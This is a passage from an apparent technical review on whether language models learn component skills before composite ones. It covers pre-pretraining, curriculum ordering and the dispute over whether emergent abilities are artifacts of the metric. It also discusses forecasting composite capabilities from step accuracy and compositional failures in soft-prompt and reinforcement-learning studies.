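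The table shows the average CKA between the attention layers of models trained in the same way. Thirty models make 435 pairs.

| Grammar and model | Epochs of pretraining | Full strings, no pretraining | Full strings, pretrained | Subgrammar strings, no pretraining | Subgrammar strings, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python-like, two layers | 10 | 0.258 | 0.281 | 0.298 | 0.339 |
| Python-like, two layers | 20 | 0.249 | 0.303 | 0.288 | 0.348 |
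| Python-like, four layers | 10 | 0.249 | 0.323 | 0.295 | 0.347 |
| Three-part, small two-layer | 2 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.252 |
| Three-part, small two-layer | 4 | 0.214 | 0.229 | 0.236 | 0.262 |

With 20 epochs of pretraining, similarity on full strings rose 22%, from 0.249 to 0.303. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, became slightly less similar (0.535 to 0.511). For the four-layer model, the paper reports an 8.3% rise in similarity, from 0.249 to 0.323, but that would be a 30% rise, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Either way, the four-layer models became more alike without reaching a lower loss.

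Schulz and colleagues also tested whether the networks organise strings by subgrammar, which a high CKA doesn't show. In the best quarter of the two-layer models, they measured how close different strings were to each other inside each network. In the attention layers, average cosine similarity rose with pretraining from 0.660 to 0.743 among strings made only of the subgrammar, and from 0.835 to 0.876 among strings without it. The two groups also moved further apart relative to the similarity within each. The researchers conclude that pretrained models separate the two kinds of string better. That seems right, but the two kinds may also contain different symbols, so some of the separation could come from vocabulary instead of structure.

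### Brackets before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained language models on artificial languages before English, a method known as pre-pretraining. They used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and about 665 million tokens of web text, and compared four artificial languages:

| Language | Example | Later loss on English, compared with no pre-pretraining |
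|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets of one kind | `((()))` | Lower |
| Nested brackets of 64 kinds | `([{}])` | Lower, second best |
| Brackets of 64 kinds that may cross | `([{])}` | Lowest |
| A string followed by its copy | `123123` | Higher |

Hu and colleagues had predicted that the best language would have hierarchical structure, as English does, and that transformers could learn it in a way that extends to longer strings. Crossing brackets meet both conditions, but according to the theory the researchers use, nested brackets of many kinds meet only the first.

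Pre-pretraining on crossing brackets helped most after 500 steps, or about 30 million tokens, and further training on them raised the later loss on English. Training on random strings for 500 steps was worse than no pre-pretraining, so a warm-up on arbitrary data doesn't help. Imitations of the crossing-bracket language with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples, but without its rule, all worked less well than the real language, which suggests that the dependencies between brackets matter.

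In a larger test, a model with 1 billion parameters was trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English. When the same model was trained on crossing brackets first, it reached the same final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Both runs were still very short compared with the 300 billion tokens used to train the standard Pythia models.

Hu and colleagues also found evidence that the model reuses what it learns from brackets. After pre-pretraining, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for the bracket language. Once the model had also learned English, they disabled the other half. The model then did worse on English than with all its heads, but better than with a random half. The heads that had handled brackets had therefore become important for English, which faster learning alone wouldn't have shown.

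Still, this only loosely counts as teaching simple parts first, because brackets aren't a subgrammar of English and the simplest bracket language wasn't the most useful. The experiment supports teaching a related structure first, but it didn't examine the order in which the models learned skills.

### Logic before English

*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) did compare the order in which models learn things, in much longer training runs. The researchers trained four versions of a model with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One version started from scratch. The others were first trained on roughly 2.6 billion tokens of logical derivations, brackets or simple algorithms such as sorting. For the derivations, the model was given the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and had to write the next step. For example, it could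 derive "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". The researchers then kept most of the network but replaced the layers that read and write symbols, because English has a different vocabulary.

By the end of training, the logic and bracket versions both had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 11.074, compared with 11.183 for the version trained from scratch. Their loss was only about 0.01 nats lower. On BLiMP, the benchmark of sentence pairs, all four versions levelled off at around 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens.

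The differences were larger on 17 tasks from the suite that Liu and colleagues built. Final average accuracy was 87.4% for the logic version, 80.3% for brackets, 76.8% for algorithms and 77.3% for the version trained from scratch. Cheng and colleagues report that the logic version reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the version trained from scratch. But the version trained from scratch ended at 77.3%, so the saving is imprecise. Either that version passed 80% and fell back, or the 36 billion figure counts only to the end of its run.

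The averages are fragile too. One of the 17 tasks has a single test item, so if all tasks count equally, that item alone can move the average by 5.9 points. The main results also come from one run per version. The researchers kept only tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained version reached 80%, which would have excluded any task that only the version trained from scratch learned.

Six of the 17 tasks are composites, but they are weak tests of combining skills. In four of them, the answer is always the first letter of the input, sometimes with a change of case. A model can solve "reverse the word, then give the last letter" for "Afghanistan" by copying the "A". The other two composites have only six items each.

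Cheng and colleagues compared the order in which the versions learned the tasks:

| Versions compared | Tasks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch and logic | 14 | 0.801 |
| From scratch and brackets | 14 | 0.800 |
| From scratch and algorithms | 10 | 0.768 |
| Brackets and algorithms | 11 | 0.768 |
| Brackets and logic | 15 | 0.557 |
| Algorithms and logic | 13 | 0.904 |

The number of tasks varies, presumably because each comparison includes only tasks that both versions learned. If so, shared failures can't raise these correlations as they could in Liu and colleagues' comparison of models. But the samples are small. With 14 tasks, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.45 to 0.94, so the low value for brackets and logic may be due to chance.

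Measuring how much the order varies without any intervention would require repeated runs of the same version. Evanson and colleagues' 48 copies of GPT-2 agreed at 0.743, though on different tests and with a different measure, so a correlation near 0.8 doesn't clearly show that the order changed. Logic training seems to have affected speed and final accuracy more than order.

It did have a lasting effect inside the network. In the final models, the middle layers of the logic version were less similar, as measured by CKA, to those of the model trained from scratch than the other versions' middle layers were. The logic version also lost less accuracy when 40% of its weights were removed. Its average accuracy on the tasks fell by 14.4%, compared with 24.7% for the model trained from scratch.

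### Sorting ordinary text

Pre-pretraining adds new data, so it can't isolate the effect of order. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) kept the data fixed and changed only its order. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a collection of text and code. Each model saw the same 2,048-token samples, either in random order or sorted from low to high on one of three scores: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. For a model with 1 billion parameters, they compared only random order with sorting by verb variety.

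These orders run from easy to hard in the sense that samples with higher scores generally had a higher loss in trained models, with average correlations from 0.62 to 0.76. But the low-scoring samples included much code, structured data and specialised vocabulary, unlike the language a child hears first. Sorting by word frequency put text with rare words at the beginning, whereas Bengio and colleagues had started with the most common words. It also put much of the text from GitHub and StackExchange early and much of the web text late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore don't attribute their results to linguistic difficulty alone.

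They looked for stages by calculating 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size, and fitting a hidden Markov model to the results. This method assumes that training passes through a few hidden states, five in this case, and estimates which state each checkpoint is in. Training went through the same sequence of states under every data order, and sorting mainly changed how long training spent in each state. This is good evidence that the broad course of training doesn't depend on these orderings. It is weaker evidence about the order in which models learn skills, because two models could have similar weight statistics and still learn grammar and facts in different orders.

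Sorting did help the smaller models in some ways. In models with up to 70 million parameters, random order produced noisier gradients, measured as the variance between batches divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Sorted data also preserved accuracy on some tests later in training. When the researchers reversed the verb order in a small model, much of the accuracy advantage disappeared, so the direction seems to matter. At 410 million parameters, the differences in stability were smaller. Elgaar and Amiri also cite earlier studies, some of which found negligible effects at scale while others found gains for larger models.

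*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports a more positive result. In three of its experiments, a model trained on data sorted from easy to hard performed best before the end of training and then got worse. The researchers shuffled the data each model had seen up to its best checkpoint and trained a new model on it. The new models beat models trained on all the data in random order, so leaving out the hardest text helped. The original models, which saw the same data in sorted order, did better still. However, the researchers chose these three cases because of their early peaks and measured the sorted models at those peaks, which probably exaggerates the benefit of order.

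### Helpful orders and natural orders

A model can benefit from being taught the parts first even if it wouldn't learn them first on its own, as happened with the small transformers of Schulz and colleagues. Pretraining on the parts changes the weights from which the model starts learning the full grammar, and better starting weights can help regardless of the order the model would otherwise have followed.

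Even when a model learns the simple parts first, teaching them first doesn't necessarily help. The transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained learned to count single symbols before pairs, but the first step seemed to delay the second, so a curriculum that spent extra time on single symbols would probably have slowed them down.

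## How the measure decides the answer

A model can improve on a whole task and its parts at the same time and in the same proportion, yet seem to learn the parts long before the whole. This apparent order can depend on whether the researcher plots loss or accuracy.

### One run, two verdicts

Suppose a task takes five steps, such as writing a five-digit answer, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. Its log loss on the whole answer is −log p⁵ = −5 log p, which is five times its loss on one step. The table follows one training run in which p rises from 0.1, the probability of guessing one of ten digits correctly.

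| p | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, five steps | Loss, one step | Loss, five steps | Share of the initial loss removed, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.001% | 2.30 | 11.51 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.2% | 1.20 | 6.02 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.69 | 3.47 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 33% | 0.22 | 1.12 | 90% |
| 0.87 | 87% | 50% | 0.14 | 0.70 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 0.11 | 0.53 | 95% |

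The losses on the single step and the whole task fall together throughout. But if the pass mark is 50% accuracy, the model passes the single step at p = 0.5 and the whole task only at about p = 0.87. A researcher who saw only the accuracy curves would correctly report that the model mastered the step first, but might wrongly conclude that it started learning the whole task late.

A small test makes this worse. Liu and colleagues' task, in which models turn words like "run" into "RUNNING", has 178 items. On a five-step test of that size, a model with p = 0.3 would get every item wrong about 65% of the time, even though it has already removed nearly half of its loss.

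Real steps differ in difficulty and are not independent. If a model's errors tend to fall on the same items, its accuracy on the whole task is higher than p⁵. In the extreme case, it gets either all five steps right or none, and its accuracy on the whole task is p, the same as on each step.

### What each choice can detect

Loss can fall while every answer is still wrong, so it suits the question of when learning starts. It can't show when the answers become usable, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to the skill, such as the model learning which symbols occur in the text. Accuracy shows when answers become usable but misses most of the improvement before then. Token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, lies between the two. In the five-step example it is about 5(1 − p), so it falls from 4.5 at p = 0.1 to 2.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.5 at p = 0.9.

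Onsets can show what emergence times miss, but an early onset on a composite task can come entirely from improvement on its components. In the example, the loss on the whole task falls from the start only because the model gets better at the steps, and there is nothing else to learn. If combining the steps were a separate skill, the loss could fall just as early even if the model began learning that skill late.

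With an absolute threshold, a pass means the same thing on every task, but some tasks may never pass. Suppose training ends at p = 0.9, with 90% accuracy on the single step and 59% on the whole task. If the threshold is 80% accuracy, the single step passes and the whole task never does. If the threshold is relative, at 80% of the model's own best accuracy, the step passes at p = 0.72 and the whole task at p = 0.86. Both tasks then have an emergence time, but the model passes the whole task while still getting more than half of the answers wrong. The choice of threshold also affects comparisons between models. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the order of emergence was much less consistent across models under relative thresholds.

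An average over many items shows the general direction, but opposite changes can cancel out, as they did for singular and plural verbs in the GPT-2 study. Looking at subsets can reveal these changes, but with enough subsets, a few will show a jump by chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) make this point in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* about BIG-Bench, which has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and results for about ten model families. They estimate around a million combinations, but their figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough to produce some false alarms.

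Widely spaced checkpoints hide onsets, and they can also make steady progress look like a jump. If p rises steadily from 0.7 to 0.95 between neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy on the five-step task goes from 17% to 77% with no measurements in between. The same applies to comparisons across model sizes. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the two largest differed by a factor of 26.

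The last choice is the unit of time. Suppose two skills each take 1,000 relevant examples to learn, and one occurs in every tenth string and the other in every hundredth. The model then needs 10,000 strings to learn the common skill and 100,000 to learn the rare one, even though both take the same number of relevant examples. The number of training steps alone therefore can't show whether a skill was learned late because it is hard or because it is rare.

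Other studies, like Cagnetta and Wyart's, measure progress by the amount of training data. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* examines diffusion models, which generate images or other data by removing noise in stages. These models learned local patterns first and produced coherent wholes only as they saw more examples.

### The studies side by side

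The table places the main cases by these choices.

| Case | Score | Moment compared | What each curve covers | Time axis | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz and colleagues | KL divergence | Whole curve | One subgrammar | Training time | Parallel |
| Evanson and colleagues, early slopes | Accuracy on sentence pairs | Onset | Groups of tests the models eventually learned | Every 100 steps | Parallel |
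| Evanson and colleagues, ranking | Accuracy on sentence pairs | 90% of final accuracy | One test | Every 100 steps | Stable order |
| Liu and colleagues | Exact match | 80% accuracy | One task | About 20 checkpoints | Components mostly first |
| Cagnetta and Wyart | Loss | Drops in the curve | The last token | Number of training strings | Stages, by level |
| Michaelov and colleagues | Fit to n-gram models | Rises and peaks | All test words | Training steps | Short contexts first |
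| Chen and colleagues, on BERT | Attention and accuracy | Sharpest upturn | Grammatical relations and sentence pairs | Training steps | Attention first, then grammar |

The two studies that compared separate skills from the start of training found that models learn them in parallel, and the pass marks produced an order. But the choice of measure doesn't explain everything. Cagnetta and Wyart found stages in the loss itself, so a pass mark can't have produced them.

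### The dispute over abrupt abilities

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute about large models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. (The emergence times above use the word differently, for changes within a single training run.) Some of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly, at unpredictable model sizes.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the scoring method produces many of these jumps. Suppose each tenfold increase in size halves a model's loss per token, starting from 1.6. Accuracy on a five-token answer then rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%. On a 100-item test, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would often get only one or two right, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. Over the same range, the average edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens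 per answer, falls gradually from 4.0 to 2.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5.

They tested this by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger, while the edit distance between the same answers and the correct ones fell smoothly. With more test problems, even the smaller models scored above chance. They also created a jump on purpose, by changing how they scored small transformers that classified handwritten characters. Accuracy rose steadily with model size when each character was scored separately, but abruptly when the models had to get several characters right in a row.

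Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed BIG-Bench and found that two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. This would mean less if most of the benchmark's scores also came from those two measures. They explicitly leave open whether language models can have emergent abilities, and claim only that some of the reported ones seem to be products of the analysis.

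*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the emergence score used to screen for jumps. This score divides the total gain by a typical gain between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared gain). If four models get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, the emergence score is 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the cutoff, although the last gain looks like a jump. An even rise over four models would give 3, so the score does differ between the two cases, and the objection is really to the choice of cutoff. With only four models, it is also hard to tell a jump from a steep but smooth rise. The survey's stronger objection is that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, still show discontinuities when the measure changes.

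### When the smooth measure misleads

A smooth curve can be as misleading as an abrupt one. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on pictures of circles and triangles, each red or blue and large or small. The models saw only some of the combinations in training and then had to draw the others. Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that each picture had the right shape, the right colour and the right size, and the main score was the product of the three.

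This product rose suddenly, at around the 40th pass through the data, for small blue triangles, which by the paper's count differ from every training class in at least two properties. An additive score from the same classifiers rose smoothly. The separate curves show that the two scores differed because the model got shape and size roughly right early on but kept drawing the shape in red, the more common colour, until late in training.

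Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model scores 0.95 on shape, 0.95 on size and 0.1 on colour. The average is 0.67, which looks like good progress, but the product is only 0.09. Once colour reaches 0.9, the average is 0.93 and the product is 0.81. The product rises more abruptly, but it is more informative here because the model couldn't draw a small blue triangle until it learned to change the colour.

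Both groups agree that multiplying scores makes progress look more sudden, but they disagree about which curve is misleading. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the dispute is also about what a score means for actual mastery of a task. The mathematics can't settle it. A smooth measure is better for forecasting a larger model's loss, but judging whether a model can do a task requires deciding how many errors are too many.

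Okawa and colleagues also give a toy model. Each of n simple abilities has a probability q of appearing at each step and never disappears once it is there. The composite ability needs all of them, so the probability that the model has it after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − q)^t)ⁿ.

With q = 0.05, a single ability is more likely than not to have been learned after 14 steps, a composite of five after 40, and a composite of ten after 53. The waiting time grows slowly as composites get larger. Okawa and colleagues describe the curves for larger composites as much sharper, but this is true only relative to the waiting time. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 43 steps for one ability and 56 for a composite of five. The composite rises more slowly, but it looks sudden because its curve starts out flat.

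In this model every ability can appear from the first step, so nothing waits for anything else, and the composite still comes last.

### Late rises that survive a continuous score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reply most directly to Schaeffer and colleagues in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 sets of questions. When they plotted the scores against the model's overall training loss instead of time, the three sizes followed the same curves.

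On eight of the 12 sets, accuracy improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese respectively, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It too stayed flat until the same point. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. This score fell earlier, although the models knew no more of the answers. A model that always gives 0.7 to an arbitrary option and 0.1 to each of the other three has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it learns only to give each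 option 0.25, its score drops to 0.75. The models did not get below 0.75 until their loss reached about 2.2.

This is good evidence that some scores start to rise late even on a continuous measure. However, Du and colleagues didn't test GSM8K this way, and its exact-match scoring may explain some of its flat stretch. They also found that the late rise was gradual, not a jump.

A late start on an exam also doesn't show that anything abrupt happened inside the model. Suppose a question with four options requires five hidden steps, each with probability p, and the model guesses if any of them fails. Its average probability for the right option is

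p⁵ + (1 − p⁵)/4.

The score is 25% at p = 0.3, 27% at p = 0.5 and 50% at p = 0.8. Although it is continuous, it barely rises between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, while every hidden step improves. In the five-digit example, each digit appears in the answer, so the log loss measures progress on each one. In a multiple-choice exam, only the last result is visible, and switching from accuracy to probability can't reveal the steps before it. Du and colleagues suggest that the four late sets are harder, and hidden steps could be one reason.

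Other replies look for abrupt changes more directly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed. When the models add longer numbers than they saw in training, their scores cluster into two groups instead of spreading around one average. The clusters remain when the score is the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This measure depends only on the worst token, so the clusters can't come from multiplying per-token probabilities over a long answer. They show that runs end up in different states, but not how quickly any one run gets there. An average over such runs could rise smoothly without matching the path of any single run.

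*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length, vocabulary and a KL divergence. The agreement is suggestive, but the measures are probably not independent, since a change in the words a model produces could shift several of them at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as disputed.

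A sharp or late rise can therefore remain under a continuous score for several reasons. The score may measure only the end of a chain of hidden steps. One necessary part may itself come late, as colour did. Or partial knowledge may be almost useless until a mechanism is complete, as with parity or the two-layer circuit that counts pairs of symbols. The model itself has changed abruptly only in the last case. A continuous score does rule out a jump that comes purely from requiring every visible token to be right.

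### A test that would separate the three claims

No single study in the table can settle whether a model masters the parts first, starts on the whole only after mastering them, or needs them to learn the whole. An experiment that controlled the training data could test all three claims in small models.

The training text would contain exercises in two invented operations, f and g, and in the composite "f, then g". Each answer would be one of 100 symbols. Artificial exercises let an experimenter remove the practice in f alone and keep the composite. This is harder in ordinary English text, where removing all fully capitalised words to test whether "RUNNING" depends on learning capitals would also remove "RUNNING".

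Researchers would need to save checkpoints every few steps at first, but could save them less often later. At each one, they would divide the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all 100 symbols. A model that had learned only the answer format, or which symbols can be answers, would then still score about 1%, the same as guessing.

If a and b are the average scores on f and g, a model that solves the composite whenever it gets both steps right, and guesses otherwise, should score about

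ab + (1 − ab)/100.

For a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the predicted composite score is 31%. When both components have reached 10%, the prediction is only 2%, so a composite that looks flat at that point is not evidence of a late start. Comparing the real composite score with this prediction is more informative than looking at either curve alone. If the two rise together, the model has little to learn beyond the components. If the composite stays at 1% until f and g are nearly perfect and then catches up, learning is sequential. If it rises above the prediction, the model has probably found a shortcut.

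To test whether the composite depends on g, the researchers would train more models, replacing the separate exercises in g with an unrelated task that is equally common and equally hard. They would keep the number of composite exercises the same. Other models would get the exercises in g only after 10,000 steps. If performance on the composite consistently starts to improve soon after those exercises begin, the composite depends on g. If it starts improving at the usual step but the models take longer to master the composite, g helps but isn't necessary. Models could also learn the composite sooner without g, as they did with pair counting when Edelman and colleagues made single-symbol counts useless.

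Varying the amount of g would be more informative than removing it. Okawa and colleagues similarly varied the number of training images in one class from 0 to 300. Their model learned to change colours after about ten images of the relevant class, but learned to change shapes only above a threshold.

The intervention could fail in two ways. It might harm the model in general, as the penalty on syntactic attention did in BERT, so the researchers would also have to check the loss on unrelated text. The composite exercises might also teach the model g. If its score on g rises even without separate exercises, the intervention hasn't removed the component, and an unchanged learning curve for the composite doesn't show whether learning the composite depends on learning g.

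## Watching for capabilities during training

Developers want to know what a model can do before training ends, both to catch a failing run early and because some skills are dangerous. Liu and colleagues point out that a run may cost millions of dollars, yet developers follow it mainly through the average loss and occasional benchmarks. When a model stops improving on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, its score doesn't show whether the problem lies in the arithmetic, the planning or the wording. They suggest testing simple tasks and composites of them throughout training, to see whether skills appear earlier or later than expected. How much these tests reveal depends on whether models learn the components before the composites.

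### What a low score means

If models learn components before the tasks that combine them, a tester who sees that a model has mastered a component can expect that the composite tasks may soon start to improve. While a component is still at chance, the tasks built on it can't have started improving. If models learn both in parallel, composite tasks may already be improving before their components are mastered, even while a component still scores at chance. In the five-step example from the previous section, a model whose loss had already fallen by 70% completed only 3% of the tasks. To detect such progress, the tester needs a score that improves early, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, or a separate test for each step.

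A fairly stable order of mastery does not guarantee advance warning of a composite skill. In Liu and colleagues' study, a tester who waited for every component to pass before testing a composite would have been too late for 22 of the 76 composites. Others may have passed at the same checkpoint as their last component, which would also have given no advance warning.

When a model has mastered the components of a capability, there is good reason to add tests for the whole capability. Testing before then is also worthwhile. Some of those early tests will be unnecessary if the model learns the parts first, but a tester who waits for the parts will discover the capability too late if the model learns everything at once.

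### A forecast from single steps

Suppose a task has five steps, and a tester measures the model's accuracy on single steps at three checkpoints. If the steps are equally hard and their errors are independent, accuracy on the whole task is the fifth power of accuracy on one step.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy on one step | Predicted accuracy on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 29% |
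| 3 | 0.84 | 42% |
| 4 (forecast) | 0.88 | 53% |

The forecast of 0.88 assumes that progress keeps slowing, with gains of 8 and 6 points followed by a gain of 4. If the error rate instead keeps shrinking by the same proportion, as it did from 0.30 to 0.22 to 0.16, the next value would be about 0.117, which gives 54% on the whole task.

At this stage the method adds little, because a straight line through the whole-task scores would give 55%. It is more useful earlier. If step accuracy is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 at three checkpoints, whole-task accuracy is only 0.2%, 1% and 3%. A straight line through the last two whole-task scores predicts about 9% three checkpoints later. If step accuracy keeps rising by 0.1 per checkpoint, whole-task accuracy will be 33% by then.

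### Four ways to get it wrong

An average over steps can hide a bottleneck. Four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.40 average 0.84, but their product is 33%, not the 42% that five steps at 0.84 would give. Unless the weak step improves, success on the whole task can't exceed 40%, even if the other four become perfect. The tester should therefore measure each step separately and multiply the results.

Correlated errors usually have the opposite effect, making the whole-task score higher than predicted. Suppose half of the test items are easy, with an accuracy of 0.96 on every step, and half are hard, with an accuracy of 0.72. The average is again 0.84, but the model completes 82% of the easy items and 19% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. A tester can detect this by comparing the prediction with the measured whole-task score at earlier checkpoints, if that score is high enough to measure.

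Shortcuts also make the forecast too low. A model that learns to produce the answer directly doesn't need the steps. Minniti and colleagues, for example, found that their networks learned common composite tasks before the simpler tasks they contained. For a dangerous skill this is the worst kind of error, because the model acquires the skill while its scores on the steps stay low.

Small test sets can make the forecast almost useless. With 100 items, a measured step accuracy of 84% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Raising both ends of that range to the fifth power gives a forecast between 27% and 63% for the whole task.

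Extrapolation magnifies the noise. Continuing the slowdown means calculating

next value = 3 × (third) − 3 × (second) + (first),

which also multiplies the errors in the latest two measurements by three. Even with 1,000 fresh items at each checkpoint, the 95% range for the next step accuracy runs from about 0.77 to 0.99, or from 28% to 94% on the whole task. With 10,000 items it is 43% to 64%. Reusing the same items cancels some of the noise, and so does fitting a smooth curve to many checkpoints. But three checkpoints and a few hundred items can't support a forecast of 53% with any precision.

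### Skills that work alone but not together

All of this assumes that a model that can do the parts can also combine them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a setting where this assumption fails badly. The researchers froze several small language models and taught them skills through soft prompts, which are blocks of 20 learned vectors placed before the input. They trained each block separately. One block made the model shift a string of digits to the left, so that 26647378 became 66473782. Another made it swap neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. Other blocks edited a name or a total in a short record.

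The researchers then put two blocks in front of the same input and asked the model for the combined result. They compared this with two separate calls, in which the model applied the first skill and then applied the second to its own output.

| Task and model | Both skills in one call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
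| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

In the record tasks, the comparison includes only pairs of skills that each reached at least 90% accuracy alone. If errors on the two skills were independent, accuracy on both together would be at least 81%, more than ten times the best result from a single call.

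Compatibility seems to depend on what appeared alongside the blocks in training. The digit skills had a median accuracy of 100% when combined with operations that the model already knew and that had appeared next to them in training. The researchers also retrained skills next to fixed partner blocks. On two Qwen models, the median accuracy with those partners was 98.0% and 95.3%. It fell to 12.7% and 0.5% when the researchers replaced the partners with other blocks for the same operations, although every replacement scored at least 90% alone. Leaving 20 empty positions between a block and its input almost eliminated the skill in 63 of 66 cases, so layout may have caused part of the problem.

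We can probably infer little from these results about the order in which an ordinary model learns skills. In pretraining, all skills change the same parameters and occur together in the text, whereas most of these blocks were never trained together. The study also has no sequence of checkpoints. But it does show testers that high scores on component skills don't guarantee a high score on a composite task, even when the task only requires using those skills one after another.

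It also shows how much the test procedure matters. A tester who allowed only one call would conclude that the smallest Qwen model can hardly combine digit skills, while one who passed the output back to the model would find that it can combine them perfectly. The second procedure is a different test rather than a fairer version of the first, because it gives the model more computation and an explicit intermediate result. But a user could also pass the output back, so a tester looking for dangerous capabilities should try it.

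A model can get worse at a component skill as it gets better at the combined task. When the researchers retrained one block of a failing pair on eight examples of the combined task, median accuracy on that task rose to between 4% and 52%, depending on the model and training sample. Accuracy on the retrained block's original task fell to between 1% and 23%. Training on the original task at the same time largely prevented this loss, but used twice as many examples. A tester who measured the component skill only at an earlier checkpoint would have missed the drop.

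### Practice on the parts and practice on the whole

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used reinforcement learning (RL) to change the model's own parameters. In RL, a model tries to solve problems, and a reward makes successful attempts more likely. Developers commonly apply it after pretraining to improve reasoning.

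The tasks involved data structures such as lists and search trees. In a component task, the model made one change, such as inserting 4 at position 2 (counting from zero) of the list [1, 2, 3] to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a composite task, it made a series of changes and gave only the final state. One group of models trained on component tasks and another on composite tasks, for the same number of steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30.

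He and colleagues used three kinds of composite task. The simplest repeated one operation, such as insertion. The next mixed insertions with deletions. The hardest was building a segment tree, which requires splitting a list, summarising the pieces separately and merging the summaries.

Training on components generally improved the components but brought little or no gain on composites, while training on composites improved the composites and largely preserved or improved the components. The gap was widest for segment trees. All the models could do the separate operations almost perfectly. As the lists got longer, though, accuracy on whole trees quickly fell to nearly zero in models that hadn't trained on them, and dropped sharply from a higher level in models that had.

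The comparison isn't entirely even, because a composite of 5 to 10 operations gives more practice per example. This extra practice can't easily explain the segment tree results, because the models had almost nothing left to learn about the separate operations. But that also means practice on those operations was unlikely to change the models much, so it isn't surprising that it didn't help with whole trees.

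He and colleagues also explain why good component scores can be misleading. They prove, under some assumptions, that

failure rate on the composite ≤ C × error rate on single steps,

where C measures how well the single-step tests cover the situations that arise inside the composite. For a task with T steps, C is at least T, and it is larger if the composite leads to situations that the tests rarely include.

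In a ten-step version of their worst case, a model has to insert the numbers 1 to 10 into an empty list, one after another. It handles the first nine insertions correctly but always gets the last one wrong. If the single-step test contains each of the ten situations equally often, the model scores 90%. It would complete 35% of the lists if its errors were independent, but it never completes any. A tester can reduce the risk of such an overestimate by drawing the single-step items from the middle of real composite tasks.

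Testing only the final answer doesn't show which step failed. In experiments by He and colleagues, asking for intermediate results lowered accuracy on the final answer. Separate tests on realistic intermediate states avoid that side effect.

The same asymmetry appeared in a pilot study on tool use, where components required one function call and composites required several. These tasks are closer to what developers deploy, but the study was a single small test with one 4-billion-parameter model.

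### How reinforcement learning changes the picture

Pretraining rewards partial progress, but RL with an all-or-nothing reward often doesn't. In the five-step example, with accuracy p on each step, the pretraining loss on the answer is −5 log p. An RL reward of 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 otherwise averages p⁵. The table shows how much each changes when p rises slightly. The columns have different units, so only the trend within each column matters.

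| p | Fall in loss per unit of p (5/p) | Rise in average reward per unit of p (5p⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.31 |
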